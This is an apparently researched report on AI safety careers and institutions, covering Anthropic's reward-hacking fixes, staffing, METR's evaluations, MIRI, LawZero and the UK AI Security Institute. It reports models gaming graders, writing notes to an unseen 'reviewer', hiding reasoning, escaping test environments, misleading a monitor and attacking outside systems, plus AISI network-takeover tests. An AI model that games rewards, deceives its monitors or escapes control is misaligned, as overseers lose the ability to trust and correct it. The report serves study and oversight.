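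Anthropic's work on reward hacking shows how a research finding becomes part of the way a company makes its models. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Each task runs in an environment, which is software that presents the task and scores the result.

Anthropic discovered late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to exploit loopholes in the scoring. Staff began building classifiers to catch this during training, and later extended them into an automated review of every training environment. In February 2026 they noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to pile up disclaimers to earn a reward that staff had intended for honesty. Staff discarded three days of training, went back to an earlier copy of the model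 and changed the environments.

By spring Anthropic was producing training environments faster than staff could check them. Staff also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's chain of thought, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning. In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month while engineers rebuilt the underlying software. Reviewers flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and had to re-certify each repaired environment before it could return to training.

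To see what this filtering prevents, researchers trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked simulated outside systems and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The researchers ran several publicly available Claude models through the same cybersecurity simulations, and none misbehaved to the same degree.

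This is good evidence that many faulty environments together can make a model dangerous. It is weaker evidence that the April clean-up made the released models safer, because the researchers concentrated the faulty environments instead of leaving them in the usual mix. Some human reviewers also dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

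### Research roles and production roles

A safety researcher asks whether a method works, and the project can usually end with a paper. Someone in a production role has to keep a safeguard working on every request and every new model while colleagues change the system around it.

Production work can fail even when the research behind it is sound. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers against bioweapon requests in May 2025, but did not run the classifiers on conversations with contractors until April 2026. Making the classifiers more accurate would not have fixed this, because the problem was where they ran.

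People outside a company can hardly learn this work because they have no live training run, real requests or company code to practise on. Anthropic traced the accidental training on chains of thought to several misconfigurations in its software, some of which had built up over time. An outsider could study the effects of such training on a small model but could not have found those misconfigurations.

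The work draws on computer security, large-scale software and monitoring, which are ordinary engineering skills that people can bring from other industries. On the job, a newcomer mostly has to learn how the company's systems fit together and which faults matter most.

### How the other companies compare

The table lists the main teams and their sizes. The teams come from Arb's review and from job titles on an open letter that company staff signed in July 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) copied the letter on the day it appeared. The staff numbers come from Glass.ai's March count. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the Bloomberg column, gives the figures for OpenAI and xAI. The Google DeepMind figure is what remains of the total of 373 after subtracting the other companies' figures.

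| Company | Safety teams and their work | Full-time safety staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Alignment, interpretability, safeguards, security | 119 |
| OpenAI | Alignment; Safety Systems (including interpretability, oversight and robustness); Preparedness (severe risks); Model Policy | About 200 |
| Google DeepMind | AI safety and alignment, including teams for the oversight of advanced systems and for interpretability | About 50 |
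| Meta | Alignment and risk, preparedness, evaluations of severe risks, safety mitigations | Not counted |
| xAI | A published safety policy, but no research output on Arb's list | Two or three |

Safety staff made up 3.4% of all staff across the four companies that Glass.ai counted. Calculating each company's share requires its own staff total, and those totals vary widely. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi reproduces LinkedIn figures from July 2026: 5,567 people at Anthropic, 10,473 at OpenAI and 10,219 at Google DeepMind. Dividing the March counts of safety staff by these totals gives about 2% for Anthropic and OpenAI and 0.5% for Google DeepMind. The true shares are probably higher, since the companies may have hired more safety staff between March and July.

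The narrower LessWrong count would give lower figures, but safety staff are a small minority at all of these companies either way. The number of staff is also a poor guide to quality. Axios reports that Anthropic came first in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades with only a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which each got a C. Meta rose to fourth place, and xAI failed.

OpenAI has had the most visible upheaval. In 2024 it closed Superalignment, its team for controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, moved to Anthropic and criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, as Fortune (2025) recounts. A year later the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) still advised OpenAI to rebuild its safety capacity. Arb found no named successor to Superalignment and no public alignment agenda,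 although OpenAI was planning a new team for misalignment research.

By July 2026, OpenAI staff who signed the open letter had titles such as "Misalignment Preparedness" and "Monitorability and Alignment Science". OpenAI has therefore rebuilt some of this capacity, though a job title is weak evidence of a team's size or authority.

Researchers who want to move to a rival company, as Leike did, may have to wait. Google DeepMind reportedly holds some of its researchers to noncompete clauses that last six to twelve months.

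### A test of automated safety researchers

Some research jobs may change if AI systems can do part of the work. In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported a test of this, which they had carried out in Anthropic's fellowship programme. They built research agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and set them to reduce ten faults in small open-weight models. The faults included deception, jailbreaks, reward hacking and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. The procedure for each fault was as follows:

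1. Four agents surveyed the existing research.
2. Five other agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and wrote a short paper on it before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring agent checked the code. It rejected methods that copied a stronger model's behaviour or used test data.
4. The research agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then scored the result on three to five public benchmarks, and the agents shared their scores and code.

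The score on each benchmark was the fraction of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Chen and colleagues combined these fractions with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve even one benchmark scored zero overall.

The best method for each fault closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten faults, that method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods they chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

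For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150. Giving the agents a human idea as a starting point did not help.

The comparison with human researchers is less one-sided than it looks from the most striking figures. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human proposals 20%. But the 20% is the average for six researchers, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, and the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a direct comparison.

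Anthropic's summary is also too generous in claiming that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities. In the full results, the score for following instructions fell for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still passed because the check could only detect drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

A further experiment was closer to Anthropic's production work. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, produced training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Both figures come from Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Sonnet 5 was working to raise the Petri score, so the result probably overstates how well its method works.

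Chen and colleagues confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent reran the same method to try to get a better score by chance. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the monitor about what it was doing. None of the methods reported in the study came from cheating.

All ten faults already had good benchmarks, but the misalignment behind Anthropic's security incidents did not, and the company's pre-release tests missed it. If the results hold up, finding faults that nobody can yet measure will become a more valuable skill for a newcomer than proposing fixes for well-measured ones.

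### How much influence staff have

On 28 July 2026, staff at several rival companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The letter followed OpenAI's disclosure that its models were behind the Hugging Face attack.

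Of the 1,134 people who signed on the first day, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The total soon passed 1,200. According to a count reproduced by thezvi, the signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

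The letter shows that concern about the pace of development extends well beyond the safety teams. It is weak evidence that staff can change a company's course, because company leaders mostly agreed with them. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. The letter also committed no company to anything, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticised it for playing down the danger.

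That summer, after the security incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and stopped using higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Staff used the time to build a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, Nolan (2026) reported in September. Safety concerns can therefore override a training schedule, at least after a public failure. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents had gone unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress.

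Anthropic's security effort is better evidence of influence, because it began in early April, before any of these incidents had become public. The security team directed the company-wide effort, which took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

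This account comes from Anthropic itself. The effort also served the company's commercial interests, since a stolen model would be a serious loss. It did not cover tests run by outside organisations, where the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July took place.

### The dispute over joining

People who care about AI safety disagree about whether working at an AI company reduces or increases the risk. Supporters' first argument is that staff have access that outsiders lack. Anthropic's staff, for example, could discard three days of Mythos Preview's training because they were watching the run as it happened. Access matters less for research like that of Chen and colleagues, who worked mostly on small models that anyone can download and whose software Anthropic has released. The argument is therefore strongest for production roles and for research on unreleased models.

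Supporters also argue that safety staff influence company decisions, and the April freeze and the security effort are the best evidence of this. They can add that companies may not slow down if safety researchers stay away, since xAI trains frontier models with only two or three full-time safety staff.

Critics argue that safety staff help speed up AI development. Repairing a faulty training environment makes a model safer, but also more reliable and easier to sell. A reputation for safety also helps with hiring. Fortune reported in 2025 that Anthropic's commitment to safety seemed to have attracted some top engineers. Many of them would probably have built advanced AI somewhere else, so the effect on the overall pace of development is hard to estimate.

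A related objection is that safety staff lend a company legitimacy it may not deserve. The public and politicians may assume that a company with a respected safety team has the risks under control. Anthropic failed for months to notice its models' break-ins, which shows how wrong that assumption can be. Some critics also complain that career advisers list lobbying and engineering posts at these companies as safety jobs without warning applicants about the employer.

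The evidence on commercial pressure is stronger. "Pacing the Frontier", which AI company staff signed, says each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models. The companies' safety teams did not prevent these reversals or the weakening of other commitments.

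Staff who lose an argument inside a company may also find it hard to take their concerns outside. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote in 2024 that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies, The Hill reported. Six of them withheld their names. Nearly a quarter of the first-day signers of "Pacing the Frontier", 267 people, also withheld their names, even though some of their own executives had signed it.

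## Independent research organisations, with METR as the case

Independent research organisations do not sell AI models, so they have no commercial interest in what they report about the companies that do. Their main handicap is limited access, because those companies hold the most capable models and the records of their training. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has gained more access than most.

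Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, founded METR in 2022, according to Wikipedia's *METR*. The organisation began as ARC Evals, a team within the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate nonprofit in December 2023. METR's website lists 27 technical and six operations staff, in addition to its leadership and policy staff.

METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier companies. It is funded mainly by donations from foundations and individuals. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, and the UK AI Security Institute is also a donor. METR also earns a little from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimates that each of the organisation's main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026.

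The rule has an exception for free use of the companies' models. METR spent about $400,000 of such credits on a single investigation in August 2026. Refusing company money makes hiring harder. Barnes explains in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR needs people who understand how companies train their newest models, and so has to compete with those companies for staff.

### Measuring the length of task a model can complete

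METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete. The method has five steps:

1. Staff assemble a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score. The first version, in 2025, had 170 tasks, which took people anywhere from a few seconds to many hours.
2. Skilled people attempt the tasks. The length of a task is the average time of those who succeed, or an estimate if nobody has tried it.
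3. The model attempts each task several times, using software that lets it run commands and edit files.
4. Staff fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
5. They read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and b describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

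Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. METR also calculates an 80% horizon, which for this model is only 1 hour 10 minutes, so tasks must be about a tenth as long for it to succeed four times out of five. Together the two figures imply that b is about 0.6. The curve then predicts that the model will succeed about 66% of the time on a task that takes a person four hours, and about 40% of the time on one that takes 24 hours. The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, and the model may finish much sooner.

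METR originally found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. This trend is easier to interpret than any single figure. Tasks that a program can score have clear instructions and a definite end, while ordinary jobs often require knowledge of a particular organisation and its people. A 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model could do a day and a half of someone's job.

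In 2026 METR no longer had enough long tasks to measure the best models reliably. To locate the 50% point, it needs tasks on both sides of that point, including many that the model fails. It has few tasks that take a person more than 16 hours and considers estimates above that length unreliable, so it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours. Longer tasks are expensive to add, because timing a 100-hour task means paying several skilled people for two or three weeks each. The choice of tasks also affects the result. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours 53 minutes on the original tasks and 3 hours 57 minutes on a revised set.

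METR has since relied more on evidence from inside the companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited chains of thought. In the autumn it spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The main measure was Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which included unreleased models, so nobody outside the company could have calculated the result without its help. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

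### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it invited outside researchers to study what the agents had done and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how this worked. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra were METR staff, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research on a contract with METR, which now lists him as an employee.

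OpenAI first gave them two days on its premises, at the end of July. They wrote a private report with questions about how the company had compiled the data, and OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August. Their second report noted that the data was incomplete. OpenAI then provided a broader set of transcripts and two more days in mid-August.

The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They did not have time to read all of this, so they delegated much of the analysis to other AI agents. Greenblatt later wrote that the analysis agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

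OpenAI also limited the scope to seven questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The questions did not cover earlier incidents in training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems, or the company's plans to prevent a repeat. METR's own standard for an incident investigation is more demanding. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks an investigation should establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months.

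The public report appeared on 26 August. It included the number of agents involved, a sequence of events and an account of the agents' apparent motives. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private report, and the investigators paraphrased others. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the text said otherwise.

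Wijk and colleagues also disclose that METR depends on good relations with companies, and that a harsh report might discourage the next company from inviting anyone in. They write that this pressure affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing the pressure, which a ban on payments cannot remove.

The investigation still gave the public facts it would otherwise have learned only from OpenAI, or not at all. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted OpenAI to allow the access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash. Failing that, the commenter thought the law should compel companies to submit to an investigation after a serious incident, which METR has no legal power to do.

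### What depends on a company's consent

METR can test publicly available models without permission, but it needs a company's permission to study unreleased models, training records or internal safeguards. An earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, stressed that METR had only piloted informal evaluations with companies and had no formal access agreements.

The terms of later work still favoured the companies. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It made no redactions. The review may well be sound, but Anthropic might have blocked a critical one.

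In September 2026, after the summer's security incidents, Dario Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Anthropic began in October with six METR staff. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, they have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can object to in public.

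OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in November. The table compares the main arrangements at the two companies.

| Evaluator | Company | What it assesses | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from the models and the company's safety practices | Six people, with access similar to that of internal risk teams |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
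| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Versions of the model from that run, training data and monitoring records |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; can talk freely only with approved staff |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The company's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks on site; approved models, documents and researchers |
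| Goodfire | OpenAI | Training runs, using interpretability methods | "Deep access", without published details |

OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no evaluator could read the company's internal Slack messages. She values informal conversations with staff because they reveal questions an outsider would not think to ask. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

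Apollo can publish what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Goodfire's role differs because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares this role to contract work. He welcomes the voluntary programme as a whole but concludes that it does not meet the September pledge.

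Evaluators also need employees who feel free to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it described as violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

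Better access does not guarantee that readers can check the findings. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The study began before the September pledge and was separate from it. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster. His argument is reasonable, but it would justify withholding almost any evidence about the pace of progress. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where they have to take its word.

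The September pledges have given METR much deeper access and, at Anthropic, the right to publish conclusions the company dislikes. Both companies still choose their evaluators and could end the arrangements. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is too early to talk of "auditing" because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Access alone would not solve this problem. AI evaluators are still working out what to check, whereas accountants can check a company's books against agreed rules.

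### MIRI's turn from mathematics to public argument

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) needs access less, because it mainly tries to persuade governments and the public. For most of its history it did mathematical research. Its researchers developed logical induction, and the work on FairBot grew out of its research programme. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritise policy and public communication.

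MIRI's leaders said they now thought alignment research, including their own, was extremely unlikely to succeed before someone built AI smarter than people. They had already conceded in 2020 that the research directions they began in 2017 had largely failed. They also thought an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI was worth pursuing, because the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made the public and policymakers more willing to discuss extreme risks.

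MIRI set up a technical governance team, which studies how countries could agree on a halt and verify it. The team that worked on the theory of agents left the institute. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and Nate Soares, its president, put their case to a general audience in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The change makes sense if research cannot finish in time, because then only a delay would help. Many safety researchers at AI companies reject that premise. They expect to find and repair faults in each generation of models, as Anthropic did with reward hacking. Their dispute with MIRI is about whether this approach will still work on systems that can outwit the people testing them, which the repairs made so far do not settle.

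### University groups

Universities give researchers more time than companies or most nonprofits do. Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in 2016, and its doctoral students usually join through the university's computer science programme. Mila, in Montreal, is a much larger, general machine learning institute where only some professors work on safety. Applicants ask Mila for a supervisor and apply separately to a partner university, which awards the degree.

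CHAI can pursue research that takes many years, such as its work on assistance games. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues published the basic mathematical model in 2016, and Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues published a method for larger games nine years later. A company team that has to release a model every few months would find it hard to justify such a project.

Academics are at a disadvantage because they rarely see unreleased models or their training records. They mostly study open-weight models, which are good enough for developing a general method or testing a theory. Few doctoral students could get the 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI gave METR's investigators.

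### LawZero, a nonprofit with academic roots

Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 after developing it at Mila, the institute he founded. It began with about $30 million in donations and more than a dozen researchers. As a nonprofit, it can employ experienced engineers on one large project, which is difficult for a professor whose staff are mainly students with their own theses to write.

Bengio's proposed system, Scientist AI, has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the data. The other uses those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities rather than a single confident answer. A developer could use the system as a guardrail by asking it how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm, and blocking the action if the probability is too high.

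A system without goals can still help someone pursue theirs. A user could repeatedly ask which action would best achieve an aim and carry out the answers, making the system part of an agent. The design could therefore protect a careful developer from an unexpected failure without stopping a reckless developer. A system used as a guardrail on another agent must understand that agent's actions well enough to predict their effects, so it may need to be nearly as capable as the agent.

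### Whether to do a doctorate

A doctoral student learns to choose a question, keep working on it when the first attempts fail, and defend the answer to specialists. This is good training in research taste, the ability to pick promising questions without guidance. A short fellowship offers less practice because the mentor often chooses the project. Permanent academic posts also normally require a doctorate. It usually takes five or six years in the United States and three or four in Britain, on a stipend far below an engineer's salary.

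Adam Gleave, who studied at Berkeley's CHAI and now runs the nonprofit FAR.AI, argued in 2024 that more people entering AI safety should do a PhD. His case is strongest for people who want to lead their own research. CHAI graduates who do so include Rohin Shah, who leads safety research at Google DeepMind, and Hadfield-Menell, a professor at MIT. Berkeley admits only very strong applicants, so these examples don't show how much the degree helped.

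80,000 Hours also considers a doctorate most useful for future research leaders and does not treat it as necessary for engineers. Daniel Ziegler left a machine learning doctorate at Stanford and became an engineer at OpenAI. In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, he and Catherine Olsson, then at Google Brain, recommended learning engineering skills directly as a faster route.

The main argument against a doctorate today is that AI may change too quickly. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI hopes to have an AI system that can do research by March 2028. Someone who starts a doctorate in autumn 2027 would be about six months into it by then, and in the United States would finish in 2032 or 2033. But OpenAI may miss that target, and a student can publish useful safety research long before graduating, or leave early for a better opportunity. The choice of supervisor therefore matters a lot. A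 student whose supervisor already works on safety can contribute from the first year, while one who has to spend several years on another topic risks finding that the field no longer needs the same skills.

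## Government institutes, with the UK AI Security Institute as the case

METR can study unreleased models only when a company invites it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body and the best-funded of its kind, but it has no legal power to insist on access either. It relies on the goodwill of the companies and, as became clear in September 2026, of the US government.

### Why Britain founded it and later renamed it

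The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when it hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Ministers had little technical expertise and mostly had to rely on what companies told them about their models. The institute was meant to give the government its own evidence about the risks.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the name better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also announced a criminal misuse team run jointly with the Home Office,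 and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, and this seems to have been true of technical safety research. In mid-2026 AISI's research areas still included alignment, control and the influence of AI on people's views. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was more worried about the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* argued that the government was turning towards military and security uses of frontier models, whose own vulnerabilities could threaten national security.

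### Money, staff and legal powers

In June 2026 the AI Security Institute reported a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to the government's supercomputers. In October the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread over four years, that would raise the annual budget by about 45%.

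Some AISI teams test whether models can help with cyberattacks, carry out AI research on their own or evade human control. Others test the models' safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts in a government building in London trying to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. AISI also develops safeguards and studies how society could cope better with widespread AI. It publishes many of its testing tools, including Inspect, for other researchers to use.

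In July 2026 the government broke up the science department that had housed AISI and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister (*Machinery of Government changes*). The move brought AISI closer to the centre of government but gave it no new legal powers.

AISI cannot make a company hand over a model or stop it from releasing one. In January 2026 an MP asked what the government could do if AISI found that a model posed a serious risk of helping people develop weapons of mass destruction. The minister cited existing protections against chemical and biological incidents and a law that can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts. He named no power to delay or ban the model's release (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

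### Testing Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview show how an evaluation that begins with a company's consent can lead to a government warning. AISI receives models before release under voluntary agreements with the main developers. A minister told the House of Lords that it was one of a handful of organisations to have Mythos before release (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, and AISI then published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

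The first part of the evaluation used "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to find a weakness in a computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI averaged the results over five runs. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

These challenges test separate skills, but a real attack involves many connected steps, so AISI also used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Staff gave the model network access and told it to attack. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

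| Model | Attempts | Complete takeovers | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 10 | 3 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 16 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the simulation. It made only ten attempts, however, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The model failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office part, so the failure is little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

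AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. The simulation had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. But its performance was still improving at the 100-million-token limit, so it would probably have done better with more tokens.

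Ministers cited AISI's findings in *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*, published the week after Anthropic's announcement. They told companies that Mythos was substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model AISI had assessed before, and that AISI estimated frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight previously. AISI itself advised ordinary precautions: installing security updates, controlling who has access and keeping good logs.

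A month later AISI tested a newer version of the model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. The rise from three to six on "The Last Ones" could easily be chance. The success on "Cooling Tower" is better evidence of progress, because no model had completed it before.

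AISI clearly explained the test design and its limits but did not say in its post whether Anthropic could review or change the text. METR discloses such terms for its own reviews, and AISI's readers would benefit from the same information.

### Joining the institute

AISI recruits from AI companies, universities and the security services. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who also advises the prime minister on AI, led the governance team at OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute also needs people who are not researchers, and in August 2026 it advertised for a manager to run technical programmes on cyber and autonomous systems (AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*).

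In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with attracting top technical staff despite paying less than the private sector. In 2025 its technical jobs paid about £65,000 to £145,000. At the upper end, roughly half was a special allowance added to the normal civil service salary. A senior researcher at a frontier company in London can earn at least twice as much. In return, AISI's staff can test unreleased models from several rival companies, which few people at any one company could do.

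Most civil service jobs are open to British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in the UK, and to some other Europeans who already live there. AISI has encouraged people of other nationalities to apply, because it can sometimes make exceptions. All recruits need a basic check of their identity, right to work and criminal record. Some jobs also require national security vetting, which normally requires several years' residence in the UK. Foreign researchers may want to ask about vetting before spending much time on an application.

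Academics and officials can also join on secondment, a temporary loan from their usual employer. This suits someone who wants to keep a university post, but a project that takes years may outlast the secondment.

People who leave AISI have skills that AI companies, independent evaluators and other parts of government want. Those who join companies can improve the companies' testing. But the prospect of such jobs creates a conflict of interest, since an evaluator who hopes to work for a company has a reason not to offend it.

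### Grants to outside researchers

AISI also pays for research elsewhere. Its largest scheme is the Alignment Project, which covers alignment and control. In February 2026 AISI announced the project's first 60 grants and said that new partners had brought total funding to £27 million, an average of at most £450,000 per grant.

When the scheme opened in 2025, applicants could ask for between £50,000 and £1 million. A grant of this size can pay for a small university team for a year or more, so academics can work on AI safety without leaving their jobs. The scheme also reaches mathematicians and computer scientists who would not think of applying to a government testing body.

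Some of the money comes from partners. The first partners included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud-computing business, so AISI shares a funding scheme with a company whose models it tests. The money pays for outside researchers, not AISI's evaluations, but the partnership gives AISI another reason to stay on good terms with that company.

### How other governments do it

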